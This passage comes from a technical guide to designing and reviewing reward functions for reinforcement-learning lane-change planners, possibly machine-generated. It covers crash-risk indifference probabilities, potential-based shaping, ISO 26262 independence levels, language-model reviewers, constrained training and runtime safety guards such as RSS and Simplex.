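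Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Thirteen of the 19 clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the lane centre or for passing other vehicles. Eight of those 13 were among the ten examined in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it was safe. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate returns, and in seven of those nine, a car that crashed halfway through its trip scored higher than one that stayed parked.

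None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, though one was for a racing game, where this hardly matters. The strictest function came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It subtracted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision, with v in metres per second, or 25,500 points at 5 m/s. It would still score a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager above one that did not drive.

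Each of the ten reward functions omitted at least one outcome that Knox and colleagues considered necessary, such as passenger experience or fuel use, though they call this judgement highly subjective. All eight teams that described their design process used trial and error. Only one of the ten publications fully specified its reward, discount factor, step length and end conditions.

People wrote these functions for research, not for cars on sale. They are still relevant to machine-written rewards, because a language model learns from published code and papers, and a search loop automates the trial and error. Knox and colleagues warn that such tuning can fit a reward to one training algorithm and one length of training, with unknown effects elsewhere. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards and found no other framework for validating them. They consider the check for loopholes impractical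 by hand in a domain as complex as driving. That seems right for a whole city, but less so for a planner with three actions.

### How much crash risk the weights allow

The third check finds the indifference probability, which a safety case can use. The team compares a cautious drive with a gamble that ends in either a better drive or a crash. The indifference probability is the crash probability at which both have the same expected return.

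If the planner stays behind a lorry at 24 m/s for the whole minute, it earns 0.8 points per second, or 48 in total. If it overtakes at once and drives at 30 m/s, it earns 60. If it overtakes and crashes halfway through, it earns 30 − 50 = −20. These figures leave out the small terms for jerk, short gaps and lane changes. With p as the probability of a crash,

48 = (1 − p) × 60 + p × (−20)

so p = 12/80 = 0.15. A policy that overtakes and crashes on 14 drives in 100 ranks above one that stays behind the lorry and never crashes. At the indifference point, the car crashes about once every 11 kilometres.

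The indifference probability depends on the length of the drive as well as the weights. In a ten-minute drive, the same three outcomes earn 480, 600 and 250 points, and the probability rises to 0.34 because the speed reward grows with time while the crash penalty stays at 50.

The team can also work backwards from an acceptable risk to a penalty. If the collision weight is C, a crash halfway through the one-minute drive earns 30 − C, and solving the same equation for C gives

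C = 12/p − 30

An indifference probability of 1 in 100 requires a penalty of 1,170, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 120,000. If the team's target is one crash in 10 million drives, or roughly one in 18 million kilometres, the penalty has to be about 120 million.

A penalty of that size makes training very difficult. An untrained policy crashes often, so at first it learns almost entirely about avoiding crashes, and the quickest way to avoid them is to stay in lane. The 12 points for overtaking are a ten-millionth of the penalty, and the policy may never discover them. Small rewards can also be lost to rounding, because training programs commonly store numbers in a 32-bit format in which values near 120 million are 8 apart. Adding a reward of a point or two to the penalty then leaves the total unchanged. Dividing all the rewards by a constant doesn't help much, because the ratio between them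 stays the same.

Later in training, crashes become rare, so most batches of drives contain no crash and the penalty has no effect on them. When a batch does contain a crash, that single crash outweighs everything the policy has learned about speed. For a policy that crashes once in 10 million drives, the return varies so much that the team would need about 10 million drives to estimate its average to within 12 points, which is the whole benefit of overtaking.

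A similar problem has occurred outside driving. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 50 automatically discovered rewards for training a language model to solve problems. It attributes three bad failures to harsh terms that dominated training before the model had found any good behaviour.

Knox and colleagues anticipate the objection that a realistic collision penalty would teach the car to stay parked. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The team has to finish training at the full value, because a policy trained only up to a weight of 1,000 has learned under a reward that makes far more crashes acceptable. Constraining the crash rate would also avoid the enormous penalty.

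They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the collision weight can be derived. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. Overtaking takes the planner 360 metres further in a minute, which saves about 15 seconds. If an hour of the occupant's time is worth 20 dollars (an invented figure), the saving is worth about 8 cents. For a crash that kills one person, the indifference probability is then about 1 in 140 million, which is an even stricter target than the team's. An assessor may not accept a price on life as a measure of unreasonable risk, but could at least examine the reasoning behind the number.

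The team can use the indifference probability only to make claims about the ranking, which is plainly unacceptable for the planner. The probability doesn't predict how often the trained policy will crash. A policy might still drive safely with a weight of 50 if safe overtaking adds almost no time, and bad training might produce a policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred even with a weight of 120 million.

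### Penalising risk before a crash

A collision penalty applies only after a crash, so a near miss scores the same as a comfortable pass. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that rises as the car gets dangerously close to other road users. It bases the safe distances on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the clearance a car needs in the worst case. When one car follows another, the worst case is that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible while the car behind accelerates for a moment and then brakes only moderately.

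With the constants from that work, a car following another at 30 m/s would need a gap of about 79 metres, but the planner's short-gap penalty begins at 30 metres. Abouelazm and colleagues kept the constants close to those used in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety but tested them only at low speeds, so a team working on motorway driving would have to justify its own. Even so, the 79-metre figure is a further reason, besides the German safe-distance rule, to doubt the one-second limit.

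They also made the collision penalty depend on speed, so that it is twice as large at full speed as at a standstill. They arranged the other terms by priority and scaled each to a common range, which makes the weights easier to compare. They then trained policies with and without the risk term and tested them at simulated junctions without traffic lights.

| Outcome | Half traffic, no risk term | Half traffic, risk term | Full traffic, no risk term | Full traffic, risk term |
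|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 35.5% | 19.6% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Leaving the road | 0.2% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Success | 64.0% | 73.1% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

The risk term cut collisions substantially, but the car left the road much more often, presumably because it was steering away from other vehicles. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. In a hazard analysis, the extra road departures would be a new hazard that needs its own rating. The average speeds were only about 3 m/s, and a policy that crashes on a fifth of its drives is far from fit for the road. The experiment supports adding a risk term, provided the team then repeats the hazard analysis for the whole reward function.

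### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Shaping rewards are terms that exist only to help training, such as the planner's lane-change bonus. They are risky because a policy may collect them at the expense of the real objective. One form, potential-based shaping, avoids this. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

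The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, to show how promising it is. When the car moves from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The car gains points by moving to a more promising state and gives them back by leaving it. Over a drive of T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

γᵀΦ(s at the end) − Φ(s at the start)

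because everything in between cancels out. The starting potential is the same whatever the policy does next. If the final term is zero, the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return from that start, so it can't change which policy is best.

The result holds under several conditions:

- If drives end, the potential must be zero in every final state, including a crash. Otherwise the policy can gain by ending the drive in a state with a high potential.
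- If drives never end, the potential must be bounded and γ must be below 1, so that the final term shrinks to nothing.
- The shaping term must use the same γ as the training.
- The potential must depend only on the state and stay fixed during training. (Later versions relax this, with conditions of their own.)

Among added terms that depend only on the two states and the action, this is the only form for which the guarantee holds in every environment. An ordinary bonus may be harmless in a particular simulator, but the team would have to show that separately.

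The planner's lane-change bonus is easy to convert to a potential-based reward. The potential is 0.2 when the car is in the faster lane and 0 otherwise, and it is always 0 at the end of the drive. With no discounting, moving into the faster lane earns 0.2 and moving out loses 0.2. A car that changes lanes 20 times now gains 2 points and loses 2, instead of gaining 4. The policy still gets an early reward for trying the faster lane.

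A language model could supply the potential. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a model score each state from 0 to 1 for progress towards a goal, and use the score as Φ. The optimal policy stays the same however wrong the scores are. The paper confirms this on a three-state example, where even potentials 10 to 20 times the size of the real reward left the optimal policy unchanged. The guarantee does not cover reward functions like Eureka's, in which the model can write any term.

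The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent learns quickly. A bad potential can steer exploration away from useful behaviour throughout training, and real training stops before it reaches the optimum. Hounwanou and colleagues have no results on this because they switched the shaping off in their training experiment, where it would have needed about two language model calls per step.

Potential-based shaping suggests a sensible way to divide the work. Engineers would write the true reward, tracing each term to a requirement or a stated purpose, and the generator would write only the potential. A reviewer could check that the code has the right form without judging every number in it. The search loop could then tune the potential freely, since Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a separately defined shaping reward. But shaping can't repair the true reward, so if its indifference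 probability is 0.15 before shaping, it will still be 0.15 afterwards.

The team also has to decide which terms are shaping. Knox and colleagues count rewards for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping, because distance is a means of avoiding crashes. Abouelazm and colleagues treat risk as a separate objective. If the team converted the planner's short-gap penalty into a potential, the car would lose 0.5 points on entering a short gap and get them back on leaving it, so a brief cut-in would carry no net penalty. Because the planner has a safety requirement for a one-second gap, the penalty belongs in the true reward. The team still has to derive its weight.

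## Getting an independent review of the reward

The engineers who analysed the planner's hazards may also have prompted the generator and picked the winning candidate, so they could easily overlook flaws in their own choices. ISO 26262 therefore requires checks by other people, who must be more independent of the work at higher ASILs.

### Confirmation measures and independence

Part 2 of ISO 26262, on managing functional safety, calls these checks confirmation measures. *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a 42how trade article on parking-brake development, explains the three kinds in the 2018 edition. A confirmation review checks a key work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, against the standard's requirements. A functional safety audit checks whether the team followed the processes in its safety plan. A functional safety assessment draws on both to judge whether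 the safety measures achieve functional safety. On this reading, a reward function with perfect paperwork but a collision weight that is far too low could pass the review and the audit, and only the assessor would have to object.

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, lists the software parts of the safety plan, safety analyses, safety concept and safety case as needing a confirmation review. Technical documents such as the software safety requirements get a verification review instead. By analogy, the reward function needs a verification review, and the hazard analysis of its terms needs a confirmation review.

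The standard has four levels of independence:

- **I0:** The measure is advisable. If the team carries it out, someone other than the author must do it.
- **I1:** The measure is compulsory, and someone other than the author must do it.
- **I2:** The reviewer must come from a different team and report to a different direct superior.
- **I3:** The reviewer must come from another department or organisation, independent of the author's in management, resources and authority to release the product.

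The planner has an ASIL D safety goal, so its team should plan for I3. The people might be as follows.

| Role | Question about the reward function | Who could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification reviewer | Do the terms, units and weights fit the requirements? | A reinforcement-learning engineer who took no part in the search |
| Confirmation reviewer | Is the hazard analysis of the terms complete and correct? | A safety engineer from another department |
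| Auditor | Did the team follow its plan and keep the search records? | A quality auditor from another department |
| Assessor | Do the measures achieve functional safety? | An outside assessor, with an adviser who can read reward code |

According to 42how, the team should plan the assessment no later than the start of system-level development and carry it out gradually. This schedule suits a reward search, which takes a lot of resources to repeat. An assessor who sees the task description and selection method early can object before the team trains 80 policies.

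### The engineer who prompts the model

The independence levels describe relations between people. A language model has no superior or department, and nobody can hold it responsible for a work product. If it counted as the author, the engineer who prompted it would count as someone else and could sign the review. The same engineer could then request, accept and approve the code.

The engineer should count as the author of the code, even though they did not write it and may well find errors when they read it. They wrote the task description and chose the winner, so if they misunderstood a requirement, the same misunderstanding will probably affect both the code and their opinion of it.

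The same goes for anyone who steers the search, because they have enough influence over the reward to be a co-author. In the Gran Turismo experiments, most runs failed to produce a valid policy without a researcher's comments.

A second language model can't fill any of these roles either. Its findings are tool output, and because the model can fail to detect an error, it needs its own tool confidence level.

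### How well people judge reward functions

Experience with reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good review. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people, mostly graduate students who had used or studied the method, to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent was meant to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the participants' rewards made the right behaviour optimal, but only 47 per cent still did when the corners were opposite.

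Most participants graded each situation separately instead of adding up the reward over time. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each number looks reasonable, but the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water, so the best policy is to drink forever. A reviewer who checks only that each term of the planner's reward is sensible makes the same mistake.

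Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned the task with them, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The two rankings had little in common, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means an identical order. A review is therefore valid only for the training settings the reviewer saw, and it should be reopened if the discount factor changes.

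*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a task closer to a reviewer's. Eleven practitioners repeatedly had to choose the better of two finished reward functions for the same kind of grid world. When they saw only the functions, they were right 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They were right 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a score for how closely the reward's ranking of sample runs agrees with a domain expert's. The "expert" ranking came from the true measure of success, which a driving project doesn't have, so the benefit there would probably be smaller.

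The coefficient also helped on a harder problem. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six saw the coefficient after every change. The other five saw only the return of each sample run, from which they could have worked out the agreement themselves. Policies trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the second group's. With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

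### A review procedure

These results favour a review in which people calculate returns over whole drives. The reviewer first needs the code, the discount factor, the step length and the conditions that end a drive. Published descriptions of rewards usually leave some of this out, and Knox and colleagues suspect that rewards with such omissions are more likely to have design faults.

The reviewer checks the code against the trace table, confirming that every line of code has a row and every row has a line of code. They also look for conditions that the table leaves out. For the planner's short-gap term, they would ask which lane the code checks while the car is between two lanes.

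The reviewer recomputes the reward to check its units and signs, starting with an uneventful second at 30 m/s, which earns 1 point, and then adding one event at a time. A short gap should lower the reward to 0.5, a jerk of 2 m/s³ to 0.8 and a collision to −49. If the simulator reports speed in km/h instead of m/s, the speed term reaches its cap at 30 km/h, so the car earns no extra reward for overtaking a lorry.

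The step length matters too. If the planner went back to ten decisions a second, a minute at full speed would earn 600 points instead of 60, while the collision penalty would stay at 50. The indifference probability would rise from 0.15 to 0.34, even though the formula would be the same. At this stage, the reviewer can also repeat the eight sanity checks from the hazard analysis without looking at the team's answers.

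**Rank sample drives by hand.** The reviewer puts a set of drives in order before seeing their returns, then compares the two rankings. The coefficient is the score that filtered the Gran Turismo candidates, extended to allow for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and Y those that tie only in the reviewer's. The result runs from −1 to 1. In this invented example, every one-minute drive starts behind a lorry, and the returns again leave out the small terms, except for the bonuses that the weaving car collects.

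| Drive | Reviewer's rank | Return | Reward's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes at once, then keeps its lane | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| Stays behind the lorry | 2 | 48 | 4 |
| Overtakes at once, then weaves | 3 | 64 | 1 |
| Overtakes, with a one-in-ten chance of crashing halfway | 4 | 52 | 3 |
| Overtakes and crashes after 55 seconds | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rankings agree on seven of the ten pairs, and there are no ties, so σ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The reviewer learns more from the three disagreements than from the score. The lane-change bonus puts the weaving car above the one that keeps its lane. The weaving car also ranks above the one that stays behind the lorry, and would do so even without the bonus, because overtaking earns 12 points and no term penalises needless lane changes. The reward also ranks a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying behind the lorry, because the collision weight is too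 low.

Raising the collision weight to 100 would lower the gamble's return to 47 and increase σ to 0.6. But a gamble with a 1% chance of a crash would then return 58.7, still above the lorry's 48. The sample should therefore include a gamble at the crash rate the project is aiming for. The reviewer has to calculate its return, because a crash that happens once in ten million drives is too rare to film.

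In the grid world, Muslimani and colleagues (2025) found that 12 sample runs gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. Ranking 12 drives produces 66 pairs, but the planner would probably need more because motorway traffic is far more varied. The drives also have to differ. The runs in that experiment came from agents partly trained on different rewards, and a project can get similar variety from the policies of its rejected candidates. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the track, to judge rewards that 14 robotics experts had written for simplified driving tasks. It kept these violations separate from the reward. A reviewer could also choose drives by drawing up such a list before reading the code and making sure that the sample contains every item.

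**The reviewer should inspect the rejected candidates.** *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods like Eureka under equal conditions, describes a round of Eureka in which the language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight passed the code checks, but the policies they produced had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent. Comparing the best reward with the rejected ones can show which lines made the difference. If any of the planner's rejected candidates had a term for the vehicle behind, the reviewer should ask why the search dropped it.

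### An exercise with a published formula

The reward function in the wheeled-robot demonstration by Imrie and colleagues is short enough to review by hand. As printed, it is

R = r − c

r = (previous distance to the goal − present distance) × β

c = −0.1 if the robot is in an unsafe zone, −10 if it hits the obstacle

The sign error takes a minute to find, and comparing the reward function with the requirements would also reveal it. A collision adds −(−10), or +10, to the reward. Every step in an unsafe zone adds 0.1, and a training episode can last 500 steps, so a robot that parked in an unsafe zone could collect almost 50 points.

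The reported results suggest that the code differed from the printed formula. During training, successful missions kept increasing, while collisions increased much more slowly. In 1,000 tests, the trained robot reached the goal 60 per cent of the time. A robot that gained points by crashing would be unlikely to behave this way. But good results are only indirect evidence, so a reviewer should read the code, which Imrie and colleagues keep in a public repository. The printed formula needs correcting in any case, because another team might copy it.

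Imrie and colleagues call β a discount factor, but it acts as a weight on progress. They give no value for it, so a reader can't compare the reward for reaching the goal with the penalty for hitting the obstacle. The two conditions for c can also overlap if the obstacle is close to an unsafe zone. If the code tests them in the printed order, the penalty for a collision there would be 0.1 points instead of 10. Testing would be less likely to expose this error than the reversed sign, because it would affect only some collisions.

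The formulas for checking the robot contain a similar slip. State 2 stands for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, but the printed properties require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. Taken literally, they require the robot to crash on most missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, with the robot reaching the goal 60.4 per cent of the time and colliding 5.8 per cent of the time. Safety specialists wrote these formulas, so a reviewer should check the signs and codes in the tests as carefully as those in the reward.

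### Language models as reviewers

A language model can check far more than a person can. Eighty candidate policies make 3,160 pairs, and a person who watched two half-minute clips per pair would need about 53 hours. A model could compare every pair and also recompute every reward term in thousands of situations.

Model judges can also be good at choosing between policies. In the Gran Turismo experiments, the model's judgments matched people's almost as often as people's matched each other's. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents a search method in which a vision-language model judges policies from images and simulator data, without using the benchmark's own score. The method did better overall than every published method in the comparison except REvolve, although most of them used that score.

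Without such data, a judge can miss important details. In the same work, a vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people found the problem only when they looked at the clips. People also have trouble judging from video. When two of the researchers rated how well robots had completed their tasks, their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for care tasks such as scratching a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the scratching task while pressing on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A clip from the planner's front camera would not show the following vehicle braking, so any reviewer, human or machine, needs the measurements.

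Blind spots shared by the generator and the reviewer are a more serious problem. Suppose a generator makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 functions. A reviewer that catches 80 per cent of those errors misses two. But a reviewing model that learned from similar text to the generator may catch only 20 per cent and miss eight. These figures are invented, and none of the reward-design experiments above measured the real ones.

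The Gran Turismo experiments provide some indirect evidence. The generated functions were nearly all alike apart from their weights, so a reviewer with the generator's tendencies would probably miss a term that they all lacked. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also tried replacing the researcher's comments with a language model's. Seven of the ten final policies spent too long touching other cars or off the track, so the model's comments did not correct the behaviour that matters most for safety. These runs used GPT-4o as the generator, and current models may do better.

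A team can estimate the overlap for its own generator by collecting generated functions in which human reviewers have found errors, giving them to the reviewing model without the findings, and counting how many of those errors the model finds. Planted errors, such as a reversed sign, are a weaker test because they may not be the kind this generator makes. Even the better test leaves out every error that both people and the model missed. The model's review can therefore add findings to the human review, but a high score on this test is not a reason to shorten the human review.

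## Limiting how much safety depends on the reward

An independent review can find faults in a reward function, but it can't guarantee what a policy will learn from it. A developer could argue that the car's safety shouldn't depend on the reward. Training can enforce a separate limit on dangerous behaviour, and a run-time guard in the car can block dangerous actions whatever the policy has learned. If either worked perfectly, a badly weighted reward would make the invented lane-change planner slow or irritating, but not dangerous.

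### A limit on expected cost

Ordinary training mixes safety and progress in one score. Constrained training keeps them apart, and its formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. With r as the reward and c as the cost of violations, training has to solve

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over many drives and d is the limit.

A common method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ. The policy maximises its return minus λ times the cost. After each batch of drives, the training program updates the multiplier:

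new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the planner's cost is 1 for each lane change that makes the following vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s², the limit is 0.01 per drive, and η is 50. If the latest drives average 0.05, λ rises by 2, and each such lane change now costs the policy two more points. If the average later drops to 0.006, λ falls by 0.2. Nobody has to guess the weight.

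However, the limit applies to an average. If 1 per cent of the training drives are in dense traffic, a policy could force another driver to brake hard on every one and still meet the limit. A customer who commutes in dense traffic would see this every day. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticises constrained training for this reason, because it can still permit rare but catastrophic failures on single drives.

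If the limit is very strict, such as one crash in ten million drives, training would produce too few crashes to adjust λ sensibly. The team would have to limit something more frequent, such as short gaps, and then justify the link between short gaps and crashes.

### Guards that check each action

A shield works on individual actions rather than averages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a run-time module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they take effect. When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the shield can remove the unsafe ones. The planner has three actions, so its shield could remove "move left" whenever the gap in the left lane is too short.

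*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a table with 16 rows for this purpose, one for each combination of safe and unsafe gaps to four surrounding vehicles. The table allows a lane change only if the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in the next lane are both long enough. When all four gaps are too short, it lists holding speed as the safe action, although probably no action would be safe then.

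Moving a rule from the reward to a shield can work well. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) trains cars to join a line of closely spaced automated vehicles. Its original reward penalises manoeuvres that leave too little time before a possible collision. Without that penalty, the policies crashed fairly often in heavy traffic. Adding an external shield with the same time thresholds cut collisions to 0.1 per cent or less, and the car abandoned the manoeuvres that would have ended in a crash.

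### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A guard needs a definition of "too short". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) supplies one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whose worst-case clearances also appeared in the risk penalty that Abouelazm and colleagues designed. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum distance is

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

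or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the car behind and the car ahead. For the car behind, ρ is the reaction time, a the acceleration during that time and b the minimum braking rate afterwards. B is the maximum braking rate of the car ahead. If the distance becomes too short, the car behind has to brake until it is safe again or the car has stopped, according to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety*.

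When the planner changes lane, it becomes the car ahead of somebody else. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the driver behind reacts in one second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². Then

d = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56 = 103 metres

If the team assumes that the driver behind will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance drops to 60 metres. The longer distance would rule out most lane changes in busy traffic, and 60 metres may be too short on a wet road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes the general point that RSS needs correct measurements and physical parameters, and that uncertainty about them makes it hard to keep a car both safe and reasonably free to move.

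The motorcycle from the first section, approaching at 60 m/s, twice the car's speed, is an extreme case. It would need 485 metres, which is beyond the range of most automotive radars. A guard that allowed for such a motorcycle just outside its sensor range would never permit a lane change. The team therefore has to assume a maximum approach speed and defend that assumption in the safety case.

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to keep the car from causing an accident, but the car may still be involved in one. The top claim of a safety case concerns unreasonable risk, so a team can't leave out crashes just because another driver would be to blame.

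### A complex planner with a simple checker

Engineers can verify a short formula much more thoroughly than a neural network. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, which uses this difference by pairing a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller that takes over when the system approaches an unsafe condition.

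*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version of the Simplex architecture for obstacle detection. A neural network drives the car, and a conventional program looks for obstacles in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The program is certain to detect any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the distance to the obstacle and k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. The designers use this height limit to calculate the maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

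They placed an obstacle in the car's lane and made the network fail to detect it. The network alone crashed in all ten runs. With the checker, the car never crashed, but it stopped and did not finish the route. They then put the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The network alone finished every run, but with the checker, the car braked needlessly and finished only one run in ten.

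Lane information raised this to seven in ten, but it came from the same network that the checker was supervising. Bansal and colleagues prove that the checker can use such information without losing its guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. The checker can't use information from an earlier stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the checker.

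The guarantee assumes that obstacles do not move towards the car and that no sensor fails. It also treats two functions as independent if neither depends on the other's output, even when both use the same camera. A dirty lens could therefore affect both, and ISO 26262 covers such common causes.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 lets a team split a safety requirement between redundant elements and lower the rating of some of them, which is called ASIL decomposition. For ASIL D, the permitted pairs are C with A, B with B, and D with ordinary quality management (QM). The last pair is the most attractive for a learned policy. The letter in brackets below is the rating before the split.

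| Element of the invented planner | Requirement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Block any lane change into space that another vehicle occupies or is about to occupy | ASIL D(D) |
| Policy | Do not choose such a lane change | QM(D) |
| Sensors and software that measure gaps for the guard | Report every vehicle that matters, with its speed and position | ASIL D |
| Link from the guard to the steering | Carry out the guard's decision in time | ASIL D |

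The split moves the ASIL D work elsewhere without reducing it. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives two conditions for decomposition: each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. A guard that catches only the worst lane changes doesn't meet the first condition.

To show that the guard is independent of the policy, the team has to rule out faults that spread from the policy to the guard and causes that could disable both at once. The policy must not be able to overwrite the guard's memory or use up its processing time. The team must also analyze any shared power supply, clock, sensor or position estimate, and any shared misunderstanding of the requirement. If the same language model wrote the reward function and the guard's code, the team should treat that model as a possible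 common cause of failure.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing a hard-to-verify AI component, responsible for an ASIL D function, with a simpler monitor verified to a lower level such as ASIL B. If the monitor has ASIL B, the permitted split requires ASIL B for the AI component too. This pairing would therefore not justify QM for the policy, and the policy's developers would have to meet ASIL B for a neural network.

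The guard also needs a safe alternative when it rejects an action. ISO 26262 largely assumes that switching off a faulty function makes the vehicle safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that this is not true of automated vehicles. The planner's guard can keep the car in its lane before a lane change begins, but once the car is halfway across the line, the guard needs a plan for completing or reversing the manoeuvre.

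Even a perfect split addresses only malfunctions. An ASIL D guard can work as designed and still miss a motorcycle beyond its sensor range, which is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448.

### How guarded policies have performed

Yan and colleagues compared several ways of making a motorway policy safe. They trained and tested the policies in ordinary simulated traffic and in a version where other cars suddenly forced their way into the lane. These are the shares of drives on a two-lane road that had no collision.

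| Method | Ordinary traffic | Forced cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed and against collisions | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Limit on expected cost | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| Check of each action | 100% | 38.0% |
| Takeover by a rule-based driver | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 100% | 92.9% |

The method combines a table of safe actions with a reward machine and up to 11 networks. On a road with more lanes, its collision rate was zero in ordinary traffic but 13.4 per cent with forced cut-ins. The simulator supplied the exact position of every vehicle and the car never exceeded 10 m/s, so neither poor sensing nor motorway speed explains these crashes. A check based on safe distances can't prevent another driver from suddenly closing the distance.

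Other tests had very few crashes but are too small to support an ASIL D claim. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) reports no crashes in 100 drives at each of two traffic levels, but the true crash rate at either level could still be about 3 per cent. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combines a cost limit with a shield and reports two collisions in 400 runs. The paper gives the rate as 0.05, but two in 400 is 0.005.

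*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard to a finished policy without retraining it. The guard has five rules, covering obstacles, speed, red lights, pedestrians and steering, and it replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that the rules allow. The policy had learned by imitation rather than from a reward, so the experiment tests only the guard.

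With the guard, the success rate on 100 simulated routes with unfamiliar hazards rose from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes, and collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent. The researchers ran the tests with the guard themselves but took the figures without it from a public leaderboard, so small differences may have other causes.

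With the guard, however, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent, and more drives ran out of time. On familiar routes, the success rate fell from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent. The benchmark counts an unnecessary stop as lost time, but on a motorway it could cause a rear-end collision. The hazard analysis therefore has to cover the guard's own actions, including braking for an obstacle that isn't there.

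Intervening earlier can reduce this risk. In a simulated parking task in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a shield avoided a collision sooner and with gentler braking than an automatic emergency brake. When both intervened, the emergency brake took priority. A team that uses several guards also has to set and test their order of priority.

### Hazards that the guard and the policy both miss

The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built gets most of its information from the policy. It uses the policy's object detections and map, and checks for obstacles along the policy's planned path. If the plan steers around an obstacle, the guard narrows the area it checks so that it doesn't block the manoeuvre. This avoids needless braking, but such a guard is hard to call independent. Radar gives it some separate evidence, and in one test it detected a painted wall that the policy had mistaken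 for open road.

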